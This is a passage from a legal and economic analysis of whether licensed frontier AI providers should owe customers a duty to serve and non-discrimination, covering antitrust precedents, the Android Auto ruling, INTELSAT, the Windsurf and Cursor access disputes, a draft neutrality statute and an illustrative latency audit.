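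Hovenkamp argues that American courts have confused two kinds of refusal. Suppose a company builds the only satellites that bring fast internet to rural areas, and a would-be rival asks to sell internet service over them. Forcing the owner to agree would cut the profit that justified building the satellites. Hovenkamp calls the owner's refusal a primary refusal and would normally allow it. But if the owner blocks other companies' internet telephone services to promote its own, it is using one monopoly to gain another. Hovenkamp would treat this secondary refusal like tying, in which a seller makes customers take one product to get another. The refused firm would win if it could show that the conduct shut rivals out of an appreciable part of the second market.

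An AI provider makes a secondary refusal when it refuses access to a firm whose software competes with the provider's own application. Refusing a copy of the model's parameters to a company that wants to sell general access to the model itself is a primary refusal. Hovenkamp favours leniency for primary refusals, except where another body of law, such as regulation, denies the owner a right to exclude. A licence condition could be such a law. Hovenkamp finds that American courts currently apply a single standard to both kinds of refusal and that plaintiffs almost never meet it.

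### European competition law after Android Auto

The European Union's strict test for a duty to serve comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. The Court of Justice ruled that Mediaprint had to agree only if the service was indispensable to Bronner, the refusal would eliminate all competition from Bronner's paper, and no objective reason justified it. The service was not indispensable, because Bronner could still sell through the post, shops and kiosks. Bronner also had to show that a second delivery service would lose money even for a publisher as large as Mediaprint, not just for a newspaper with a small circulation.

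The complainant must prove more when the input is intellectual property. In *IMS Health* (2004), which concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting medicine sales, the Court also required that the refusal prevent a new product that customers would want. The EU's General Court loosened both the new-product test and the test for eliminating competition in *Microsoft* (2007), a case about the technical information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. It accepted that limiting technical development was enough, even if no specific product was blocked, and it did not count rivals' survival in a few niches as effective competition.

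The largest change came in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, which shows smartphone apps on a car's screen. Enel, an Italian energy company, had asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, its app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later on grounds of security and scarce engineering time. Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) holds that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform. It is enough that the owner developed the platform for third parties to use, not only for itself, and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The Court reasoned that an owner who has already opened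 a platform to outsiders needs less protection for its property and its incentive to invest.

Google could have defended itself by showing that the connection was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to build a template within a reasonable time and could ask for appropriate payment.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* made this distinction general. The *Bronner* conditions apply to an input that a dominant firm developed solely for its own use. If the firm developed the input for others to use and then restricts access, the Commission needs to show only that the restriction departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding rivals. The guidelines also list cutting off existing customers who compete with the supplier as a possible abuse, provided that the customers'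 orders are ordinary.

An API for a frontier model is an input that the provider built for others to use. This counts against the strict standard that Zapata Sevilla proposed in 2024 in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*. Authorities would relax the requirement of indispensability but find an abuse only where a refusal of access had no plausible purpose except to exclude competition. Zapata Sevilla wanted to preserve the incentive to spend heavily on new models, and argued that any assessment of whether technology companies have recovered their investments must count failures such as Windows Phone as well as successes. This concern is reasonable in an open market, but it carries less weight in a closed group, where licensing already protects providers' returns by keeping newcomers out.

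Regulators should watch for a side effect of the new rule, which would give a provider worried about access claims a reason never to open its model to outside customers. Selling a model through an API exposes a provider to the looser test, while a provider that keeps its best model for its own products can rely on *Bronner*.

European and American law also differ on how existing regulation affects an antitrust claim. Where legislation already requires a dominant firm to give access, the European Commission does not have to prove that the input is indispensable. The Court of Justice applied this principle to the telephone company Slovak Telekom in 2021. An access clause in a provider's licence could therefore strengthen a customer's antitrust claim under European law while weakening it under American law.

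### One refusal and three providers

Suppose three licensed providers, A, B and C, have 40%, 35% and 25% of sales. A is about to launch a legal product and refuses to supply the small company described earlier, which sells contract-review software to lawyers. B's and C's models are adequate but make more mistakes on long contracts.

In an American court the company would probably lose on the first element of the *MCI* test. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% is doubtful, and that 33% is certainly not enough. A's 40% is closer to the bottom of that scale. The company would also struggle to prove the duplication element because, although it can't build a frontier model without a licence, it can buy access to one from B or C. Denial and feasibility are easier to prove, since A has refused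 and could open an account in minutes.

The company would have a stronger case if A had supplied it for years and then cut it off while it was still willing to pay the list price, as in *Aspen*. But the defendant in *Aspen* owned three of the four ski mountains there, and evidence of bad motive does not make a provider with 40% of the market a monopolist.

Now suppose B also refuses, because it has its own legal product, and C refuses because it is short of chips. The company has no supplier left, but it may have no claim against anyone. Each provider can point to the other two as alternatives, and none controls an essential facility alone, although together they do. If the company found evidence that the three had agreed to refuse, it could sue over the agreement, and *Terminal Railroad* would be a helpful precedent. If each had decided alone, American courts would be unlikely to help, because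 they have generally declined to treat several independent firms as one monopolist.

The company's chances are better in Europe, though it would still have to prove dominance. Under the guidelines, a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period normally shows dominance, and a share below 40% makes it unlikely. A's share is exactly 40%. The European Commission accepts that a firm can be dominant even below 40% if its competitors face serious limits on capacity or customers generally depend on it. A chip shortage or a licence that capped each provider's computing power could be such a limit, because B and C could not then take on the customers that A turned away. A could not rebut a claim of dominance by showing that it was losing money, because losses do not rule out dominance.

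If the company proved dominance, then under the *Android Auto* ruling it would not have to prove that A's model was indispensable. That makes a large difference here, because under *Bronner* the models from B and C would defeat the claim even if they were worse than A's, since a less advantageous substitute still counts. It would also be hard to show under *Bronner* that A's model could not be duplicated, since B and C have shown that a company of A's size can build such a model.

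European law also recognizes collective dominance, in which two or more independent firms hold a dominant position together because links between them, or the structure of the market, lead them to act as one. Once it is established that they act as one, a combined share above 50% points toward dominance, and a single member's refusal to serve can count as an abuse of the shared position. Without an agreement or other links, the Commission must show that the firms could reach a common understanding, watch one another for departures from it, punish any departure, and count on outsiders not to disrupt it.

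A closed group would supply some of this evidence, because the licence keeps outsiders away and public price lists make monitoring easy. A common understanding is harder to show when models differ and each release changes who is ahead. Tacit coordination on prices would also prove little about a refusal to supply one legal software company. The Commission admits that it has rarely brought cases of this kind, though it expects pricing algorithms to make them more common. If the providers shared a treaty body or a joint safety institute, lawyers might cite it as the link between them, but they would need evidence that it led the providers to coordinate in the market and not only on safety.

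Authorities may also define the market too broadly. They often decide whether two products compete by estimating whether customers would switch after a small price rise. If providers already charge a cartel price, many customers will be close to switching to an open-weight model, so the authority may include open-weight models in the same market and underestimate the providers' market shares. In the earlier worked example, an open-weight model could attract customers at the cartel's price of 60 but not at the cost-covering price of 33.5. Lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about the packaging material, and the guidelines warn against it.

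A company that overcame all of this would still have to wait years for a ruling. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and won its appeal in 1983. Sun Microsystems complained about Microsoft in 1998, and the General Court ruled almost nine years later. The Android Auto case began in May 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CJEU issued ruling in investigation into Google for abuse of dominance*. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the finding of abuse in October 2025 but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. Google had released the final template in April 2021, so the ruling came more than four years after the problem had ended. Conventus Law's *Italy* notes that JuicePass was missing from Android Auto for all of 2020 and the first months of 2021, while sales of electric cars were growing quickly.

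The Android Auto case lasted longer than ChatGPT has existed. Authorities can act faster with temporary orders. In 2019 the European Commission made the chipmaker Broadcom suspend certain contract terms less than four months after opening its investigation. But the Commission had not used that power in the previous 18 years, and it must first find a probable infringement, which again raises the problem of dominance. Competition law is a poor basis for a general duty to serve, though it is still useful against a provider that pulls far ahead of the others or against providers that agree on whom to refuse.

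### A duty imposed by statute

In American electricity, a general rule extended access further than a court victory had. *Otter Tail* opened one company's lines to a few towns in 1973. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, relying on its statutory power to prevent undue discrimination, ordered every utility under its authority that owned transmission lines to publish terms on which others could use them. A new electricity supplier could then apply for service under those terms, and complain to the regulator if the utility broke them, without having to prove that the utility was a monopolist.

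The European Union's Digital Markets Act works in a similar way. The Commission designates large companies as gatekeepers for particular "core platform services", such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. It can presume that a company qualifies from its size and number of users, without proving dominance in a defined market. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules, including bans on favouring their own products and requirements to connect with rivals. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024. The process was slow, taking just over three years, but it produced rules for several companies at once.

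The act does not give downstream firms a right to use frontier models. Generative AI is not on its list of core platform services, and the Commission decided against adding it in its April 2026 review, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Commission thought broad amendments were premature after only about two years of active enforcement. The act can still apply to an AI feature inside a listed service, such as a search engine, but the duty applies to the search engine. The act does not cover an independent company that sells only API access to a model.

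The Commission has at least named AI and cloud computing as enforcement priorities. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission opened three market investigations in late 2025 into whether to designate certain Amazon and Microsoft cloud services and whether the existing duties suit cloud markets. Many businesses buy models through cloud marketplaces. Designation could make these marketplaces treat different providers' models more fairly, but it would not oblige a provider to offer its model there.

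In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people use its search function and lists the resulting duties as risk assessment and mitigation, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. These rules protect the public from harmful services, but a software company that OpenAI refused to supply could not use them to get an account.

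Zapata Sevilla argues against a new statute on access because telecommunications rules meant to prepare for competition had grown instead of disappearing after more than 20 years of liberalisation, and the same might happen with AI. This is a serious objection where a market might become competitive by itself. In a closed group, however, the government has already ruled out new entry for as long as the licences last, so it can hardly expect competition to make the access rules unnecessary.

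The Digital Markets Act lists the services that mattered in 2020, which did not include generative AI. A statute for a closed group could avoid this gap by covering every holder of a frontier licence and any model that requires one. Regulators would not have to define a market or measure shares, and a provider could not escape the duty by renaming its product. A legislature could start from a draft such as Ramzanali and Rajan's model neutrality bill.

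### A duty written into the licence

A licence condition has much the same effect as a statute, but the government can negotiate it while the provider still needs permission. American nuclear law is a precedent for adding commercial duties to a safety licence. In 1970 Congress told nuclear regulators to review how a proposed power plant would affect competition and let them attach conditions to its licence. The regulators required Alabama Power, for example, to offer a rural electricity cooperative a share in its Farley plant. A federal appeals court did not resolve the dispute until 1982, about five years after the first reactor had entered service. Congress abolished the reviews for new plants in 2005.

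The Farley case suggests that regulators should put the same access terms in every licence instead of arguing over each applicant's market power. They would also need penalties milder than revoking the licence. If a provider supplies a third of the economy's frontier models, nobody will believe a threat to close it over one refused customer, but daily fines or a temporary bar on new products would be credible threats.

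When several governments create the group together, they can put the duty in the treaty, as they did for satellites. INTELSAT began in 1964 as an American-led consortium that carried international telephone calls and television by satellite. In 1971 its members signed two permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. These were a treaty between governments and an operating agreement between the organisations that funded INTELSAT, most of them national telephone administrations. The American member was a private company, Comsat.

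The treaty's main purpose was to make satellite service available to all areas of the world without discrimination. INTELSAT had to charge every applicant the same rate for each type of use. A telephone circuit to Nairobi therefore cost the same as one between New York and London, even though heavy traffic made each call on the Atlantic route cheaper to carry. The charges covered running costs, repayment of the members' capital and a return on it. The yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 by the mid-1980s.

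Larger satellites probably account for most of that fall, so it is weak evidence that the treaty held prices down. INTELSAT also had an advantage that a group of AI companies would lack, because the organisations paying its charges also owned the system. Members had to invest roughly in proportion to their use, so they gained little by overcharging themselves. Their own customers had less protection, because in most countries the member was also the telephone monopoly and could add its own mark-up to the price of a call. An equal-price rule for model access would leave customers exposed to the same kind of mark-up if one national reseller controlled access in a country.

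Because INTELSAT's charges were uniform, newcomers could undercut it on the busy Atlantic route and leave it with the expensive routes. The treaty therefore required any member planning a separate international satellite system to consult the others first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to INTELSAT. The members' assembly could then make only a recommendation.

This protection lasted only as long as the United States supported it. In 1983 an American company, Orion, asked for permission to launch a competing transatlantic system. President Reagan decided the following year that separate systems were in the national interest, and American regulators began to authorise them, but at first barred them from carrying ordinary telephone calls. PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite in 1988. That year a consortium led by AT&T also opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic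 cable, which the treaty did not cover.

PanAmSat's operating company also sued Comsat under American antitrust law, accusing it of using INTELSAT to obstruct a rival. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that Comsat was immune for what it did as the American representative in INTELSAT, but not for its separate business as a carrier. A frontier AI treaty could accidentally protect providers in the same way if it gave its governing body immunity and they sat on it. A customer refused service might then be unable to challenge decisions the providers made there.

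Congress pressed for privatisation in a law passed in 2000, and in July 2001 INTELSAT transferred its satellites to a private company. A small intergovernmental body remained to supervise the company's public-service commitments, which included non-discriminatory access and special contracts that protected poor and heavily dependent countries from price rises. The duty to serve continued after the monopoly ended because governments imposed it on the new company before they gave up the satellites.

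The United States could open the satellite market at little risk to anyone except INTELSAT's investors. If governments closed the frontier AI market for fear of catastrophic misuse, however, they could not open it in response to high prices alone. They would have to rely on the access clause much more than INTELSAT's members did, and enforce it better.

### Customers in countries without a provider

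If all the licensed providers were in the United States and China, a company in Kenya that they refused to serve would have few places to complain. American antitrust law would mostly not help, because a 1982 statute excludes most harm suffered abroad. In *Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that statute to foreign companies that had overpaid a worldwide vitamin cartel, and held that they could not sue in the United States over foreign losses that were independent of the cartel's effect on American prices.

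Kenya could apply its own competition law to foreign companies whose conduct harms its market, as the European Union does. But the EU can threaten a large fine, and a provider cannot easily give up its European customers. A provider might respond to an unwelcome order from a small country by leaving, which would cost it very little and would deprive every other business there of its model.

A treaty would let Kenya's government complain directly to the provider's home government. The United States used trade law this way against Mexico, which had promised under World Trade Organization rules to make its dominant telephone company, Telmex, connect foreign calls at cost-based rates. The United States complained in 2000 that Mexico had not done so, won in 2004, and persuaded Mexico to change its rules. The American carriers waited nearly four years for that remedy, with the government of Mexico's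 largest trading partner arguing for them.

Antigua and Barbuda had less success when it challenged American restrictions on online gambling. It won its case in 2005, and two years later arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States kept the restrictions anyway, which shows that a small country can win a case about access and still lack the leverage to make a large one comply.

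A treaty could do better by letting refused customers bring complaints themselves. Every licence could require the provider to accept foreign complaints on the same terms as domestic ones, with the licensing authority deciding each case by a fixed deadline. The authority might still favour its own country's provider, whose profits and taxes stay at home, so the customer would need a right of appeal to an international panel. The panel's rulings would be easier to enforce if every member government agreed to collect the panel's fines from the provider's sales in that country. Kenya could then rely on penalties in markets too valuable for the provider to leave.

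The clause would also have to deal with refusals that the provider's own government orders. A provider can hardly sell to a customer under its home state's sanctions or export controls, and no government with a frontier provider is likely to sign a treaty that requires it to. But if the treaty excused every refusal the government ordered, the home state could withhold access to the models to put diplomatic pressure on other countries, and the provider would still be complying with its licence. The members could at least require the government to give the panel a reason for each order, confidentially if necessary, and to renew the order periodically or let it lapse.

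## Writing and auditing a non-discrimination rule

Utility law usually pairs a duty to serve with a rule against discrimination. Without that rule, an AI provider could accept a customer but give it slower answers, older models or lower usage limits than the customer's competitors get. Frontier providers have already had several disputes over unequal access, and the best documented began in spring 2025.

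### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a coding assistant that let programmers choose among several companies' models, with a version of Anthropic's Claude as the default. By April 2025 it was earning about $100 million a year and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount in *AI Neutrality* (2026). In May the press reported a deal. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 that month, it gave direct access to the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot but not to Windsurf, according to Tech.az's *Anthropic has limited direct access to Claude AI models*. In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would withdraw nearly all direct capacity for the Claude 3 models.

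Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. It could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf removed direct Claude access for free and trial users, who then needed their own Anthropic API keys. It also reports that Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to keep them, but some left for competitors.

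An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that computing power was short until new Amazon infrastructure arrived.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and to license its technology, and Cognition bought what remained. Two days after that sale, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, according to an update to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). A change of owner wouldn't end a chip shortage, so the timing suggests that ownership mattered more than capacity, although Anthropic was adding capacity over the same weeks.

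Anthropic still had a reasonable commercial case. A provider short of chips has good reason to favour customers who will still be buying next year, and Windsurf would probably have steered its users toward OpenAI's models if OpenAI had owned it.

In January 2026, Anthropic went further and blocked a customer's customer. Claude stopped responding to staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had been using it through Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that an xAI co-founder told them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". Gergely notes in *The Pulse* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly bar rival developers, and thinks Anthropic probably wanted to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation would be a bigger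 concern in a closed group, because a company without a licence could use API access to copy some of a licensed model's abilities.

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and would not give it the next model, Astra. OpenAI said Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated its terms.

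Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown even promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor, according to the website The State of AI. By then Anthropic was renting a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips. A non-discrimination rule matters most to customers like Windsurf, which had nothing comparable to offer when it faced a possible takeover by a rival of Anthropic.

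OpenAI extended its November deadline and then, on 2 December, reversed its decision to cut off Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models' outputs. So OpenAI found a way to manage the risk without cutting off supply. A regulator could require a provider to try such safeguards before cutting off a customer, especially a small one that could not sustain three months of negotiation.

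### The model statute, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their statute with Windsurf in mind and conclude that a neutrality rule would have prevented Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. The statute is clearly intended to do this, but its wording would leave Anthropic several defences.

The central clause forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers". It applies to charges and to practices such as access, speed, rate limits and the availability of model versions. It would therefore cover both the delay over Claude 4 and the loss of Claude 3 capacity.

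The wording follows the Communications Act of 1934, which governed American telephone companies. Under that act, if a customer shows that a carrier gave someone else better terms for a like service, the carrier must justify the difference. Under a similar rule, Windsurf could have pointed to Anthropic's treatment of Cursor and Copilot, and Anthropic would have had to justify treating Windsurf differently.

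Providers have needed a stronger defence for treating customers differently where competition was weaker. In *Orloff v. FCC* (2003), a federal appeals court let a mobile phone company give better deals to customers who haggled, partly because unhappy customers could choose another network. An AI provider could make the same argument in today's market, but it would be less convincing once licensing kept out new competitors.

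The statute doesn't define "similarly situated". Anthropic would have argued that Windsurf, as a company about to join OpenAI, was in a different situation from Cursor, and a court that agreed would have permitted the refusal that prompted the proposal. The purchase was also unconfirmed. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

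A better draft would list the differences that can justify unequal treatment, such as volume, length of commitment, technical load, payment history and past misuse, and would rule out a customer's ownership and its competing products. Under that rule, Anthropic could have reserved capacity for customers who signed for a year, provided that Windsurf could sign too. OpenAI could have cited past misuse against SpaceX, but it would have had to explain why Cursor should be held responsible for what its new owner's other companies had done.

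**Affiliates.** The rule applies to all customers, including those that the provider owns, operates, has invested in or partners with, and those that have invested in the provider. It would stop OpenAI from favouring Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI's start-up fund, over other legal software companies. It is less clear whether the rule would cover Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding assistant. Ramzanali and Rajan want neutrality to extend to a provider's own uses, but the statute refers to "customers" and "persons", and an in-house product has no contract or bill. Since self-preferencing usually benefits products like this one, the statute should define "customer" to include any product or business unit of the provider that uses the model.

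**Scarce capacity.** When computing power is limited, a provider may not allocate it in a way that favours an affiliate. The concern is realistic, since the US Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had pushed a start-up down the queue for advanced chips to serve an AI developer that was its partner. How the clause applied to Windsurf would have depended on where the capacity went. If it went to Claude Code, the question would again have been whether an in-house product counts as an affiliate. If it went to Cursor and Copilot, Windsurf would have had to show that they were affiliates. Anthropic's references to "partnerships" might have helped Windsurf show this, because the statute treats any customer in a partnership with the provider as an affiliate and does not define "partnership". A broad reading of that term could even forbid a provider to honour ordinary long-term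 contracts first.

A rationing rule would be easier to apply. If customers in one service tier and the provider's own products together want 120 units and the provider can supply 100, each gets five-sixths of what it asked for. Regulators could also rank uses, as American officials did during the natural gas shortages of the 1970s, when they put homes ahead of large industrial users.

The statute forbids any bundle of model access with a product not needed to provide the model. This ban would have done little for Windsurf. It is also too broad, because it would prohibit a subscription that combines Claude with Claude Code even if customers could buy model access separately. A narrower clause would forbid providers from requiring customers to take the other product to get model access.

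The concern behind the clause is still legitimate. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an independent coding tool, from running on its flat-rate subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month. OpenCode had been disguising its requests as Claude Code's. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, so a rival that had to pay those prices would struggle to match the subscription's price.

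Anthropic said that unauthorised tools caused faults it could not diagnose. Some users offered a different explanation: Claude Code limits how fast subscribers use the model, while an outside tool can run all night. If so, OpenCode's users cost more to serve, which could justify a higher price. A regulator would need to know how much the average Claude Code subscriber uses the model, because the heaviest users' usage is weak evidence of whether the flat price covers Anthropic's costs.

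**Switching fees.** A provider may not charge a customer for moving to another model or for using several at once. This rule doesn't cover a provider that drops a customer, which was the problem for Windsurf, a company that already offered several models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European cloud rules have the same gap, since they only protect customers who choose to leave. A minimum notice period would have helped Windsurf more. Cursor's contract gave it about two and a half months' notice, during which existing models stayed available. Loyalty discounts could also cause disputes, because a customer that loses a 20% discount by trying a second model might reasonably call that a fee.

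**Customers' business data.** This clause forbids a provider to use non-public information from another company's application to compete with that company. A provider can see which of a customer's features are popular and what users ask for. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Windsurf's data to build Claude Code, so the clause would probably not have changed the outcome. The drafting also needs repair, because the sentence begins "may not" and then starts again with "A covered company shall not", and the statute doesn't define "covered company". A harder problem is that a provider might use customers' data to improve its model generally, which would also improve its own assistant. The statute would be easier to enforce if it restricted which of the provider's teams could see the data. Another clause stops providers from making access conditional on anything the other prohibitions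 forbid, so a provider could not require a customer to sign away its data protection.

**Published terms.** Providers would have to post their prices and discounts, their policies on denying service and their rules for setting priorities. Anthropic would have had to tell customers in advance if it intended to cut off companies bought by its rivals, and start-ups could have planned for that. The clause requires only publication, but it should also require providers to follow the posted policies and give each refused customer a written reason. Public price lists can help providers collude, so there is a case for disclosing individual discounts only to the regulator.

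**Exceptions.** Providers need not serve entities that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on sanctions lists or certain national security lists. None of these exceptions applied to Windsurf. The exception for fraud and security contains a serious drafting error. Read literally, it says that nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", when the drafters surely meant that nothing prevents a provider from doing so. Even if corrected, the exception might not cover distillation, because breaking a provider's terms of service is not necessarily illegal.

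The definitions are also too broad. The statute defines a "foundation model" as any component that uses AI to produce outputs from inputs, which would include a spam filter, and it sets no minimum size for a provider. A law for a closed group could avoid both problems by applying only to licence holders.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the statute. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, with a possible role for state attorneys general and private lawsuits. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in May that Congress and state legislatures "can enact" such rules, but they named no bill. The closest federal proposal that Ramzanali and Rajan discuss is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which was introduced in the Senate in 2021 and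 has not passed Congress. It would ban self-preferencing by large platforms, probably including AI models, but only after two agencies had jointly designated the platform. States might act first. California adopted its own net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022.

### Discrimination that customers cannot see

Windsurf knew it had lost access because Anthropic told it. If a statute made open refusals illegal, a provider that wanted to weaken a rival would have to do so less visibly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) describes how a provider could do this while charging every customer the same price.

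The simplest way for a provider to discriminate against a customer is to delay its requests. Each request waits in a queue until a chip is free, and the provider decides the order. The provider also sets rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer may send per minute, and refuses whatever exceeds them. The customer can see that some answers are slow and some requests fail, but not whether the provider's own product had the same trouble.

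A provider can also hold back model versions, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. It might release a new model to everyone but give only its own product the ability to read very long documents or operate other software. Less obviously, it could answer a rival's requests with a cheaper model under the same name. An auditor could look for this by putting the same difficult questions to the provider's product and the rival's many times, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

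Routing matters when a model acts for its user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a hotel, and the assistant can search three travel services, one of which belongs to the provider. If the assistant usually picks that one, the other two lose customers even though they still have access.

These methods can be profitable even if no rival closes. Economists call the strategy "raising rivals' costs". For example, a coding tool that suffers frequent delays must buy backup capacity or lose users, some of whom will move to the provider's own tool. Besanson and Celani cite research suggesting that a dominant platform may do best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because such rivals make the platform more useful without competing strongly. Besanson and Celani therefore expect small, persistent degradations more often than complete cutoffs.

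The audit compares how the provider serves its own products and similar outside customers, holding region, system load and service tier constant. It measures latency (the time a request takes), errors and refusals. For latency, it uses the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles. If the 95th percentile is four seconds, 5% of requests take longer than that, and a programmer notices them even if the median is good.

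Besanson and Celani suggest flagging a gap of more than 15% in the 95th or 99th percentile, or in the refusal rate, if it persists over a rolling seven-day window and the provider has no documented, objective reason for it. The window prevents one bad afternoon from triggering an investigation. The method doesn't require users' private data or the model's parameters. For routing, the provider would record which services were eligible, which one the model chose, and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. An auditor would then check whether the model chose the provider's own services more often than their quality warranted.

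Besanson and Celani offer the 15% figure as an example and do not derive it from measurements of real services. A percentage threshold works badly for rare events. If refusals rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, the 20% gap exceeds the threshold, although only one extra request in 5,000 fails. If latency rises from 4.0 to 4.5 seconds, the 12.5% gap stays under the threshold, although users may notice the delay throughout the day. A provider could also keep a rival permanently 14% slower without exceeding the threshold. Regulators could reduce these problems by requiring a minimum absolute gap before flagging a difference in refusals and by investigating latency gaps below 15% that last for months.

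Small customers are harder to protect. If a company sends 1,000 requests a week, the ten slowest determine its 99th-percentile response time, and chance can move that figure by more than 15%. An auditor could pool data from many small customers or send extra test requests from their accounts. The test requests would have to look like ordinary traffic, or a provider could recognise them and answer them faster. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

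Some gaps have innocent causes. For example, a provider's own product may run in the same data centre as the model, with fewer network connections between them and shared caches of recent results. Besanson and Celani would adjust for such advantages and examine the remaining gap. A stricter regulator could ask whether outside customers can buy the same advantages. American stock exchanges, for instance, rent space beside their computers to trading firms and must offer it on fair terms.

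Poor service also isn't discrimination if everyone gets it. In May 2026, Gergely reported complaints that Anthropic had weakened Claude Code, its own product, and suggested a capacity shortage might be the cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to eightyfold.

Besanson and Celani would apply these duties only to a provider that had become a gatekeeper. They would judge this by how much downstream firms depended on the provider, how far it outperformed substitutes and whether it competed with its customers. A licensing authority could skip that inquiry and audit every licence holder. It could also adopt the penalties Besanson and Celani propose, which would rise with the provider's revenue from running models.

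### An audit with invented figures

Suppose a provider owns 30% of one coding tool and has no stake in a competing tool. Both use the same model in the same region, and each sends a million requests in a week. An auditor finds the following:

| | Affiliated tool | Independent tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All requests** | | | |
| 95th-percentile latency | 2.8 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 43% |
| Refused | 0.80% | 1.78% | 123% |
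| **Priority tier only** | | | |
| 95th-percentile latency | 2.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5% |
| Refused | 0.50% | 0.52% | 4% |
| **Standard tier only** | | | |
| 95th-percentile latency | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 5% |
| Refused | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5% |

The figures for all requests appear to show discrimination, since both gaps are far above 15%. The provider responds that it sells a priority tier at twice the standard price. The affiliated tool sends 80% of its requests through that tier, compared with 20% for the independent tool.

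The refusal counts support this. The affiliated tool had 8,000 refusals, 4,000 among its 800,000 priority requests and 4,000 among its 200,000 standard requests. The independent tool had 17,840, with 1,040 among its 200,000 priority requests and 16,800 among its 800,000 standard requests. If the independent company had bought as much priority service as the affiliated one, its tool would have had about 8,360 refusals at its own rates. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from how much priority service each company chose to buy, and the rest is well under the threshold.

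If the independent tool's 95th-percentile latency in the standard tier were 5.0 seconds instead of 4.2, and its refusal rate were 3.0% instead of 2.1%, the gaps within that tier would be 25% and 50%, so the price of priority service couldn't explain them. The tool might be sending longer requests, which the auditor could check by sending identical requests through both accounts at the same time. If the gaps disappear, the tool's own requests were the cause, but if they remain for seven days, the provider has to produce an objective reason or fix the service.

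Even in the original example, the auditor would have to check that the independent tool could really have bought more priority service. The provider might have sold most of that capacity to its affiliate before offering it to anyone else, and a comparison within each tier would not reveal this. The priority fee also does less to discourage this as the provider's stake in the affiliate grows. If the provider owns 30% of the affiliate, other shareholders bear 70% of the fee. If it owned the tool outright, the fee would only move money from one part of the company to another, and the tool could take the whole priority tier while the company lost only the sales it gave up. The regulator could prevent that by limiting how much priority capacity a provider may reserve for its own products while outside customers are waiting for it.

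## Setting fair and reasonable licence terms

A non-discrimination rule does not stop a provider from giving every customer equally bad terms, such as an excessive price or a contract the provider can cancel at will, so a regulator also needs a standard for the terms themselves. The most familiar is FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory), which comes from the licensing of patents on mobile phones and other shared technology.

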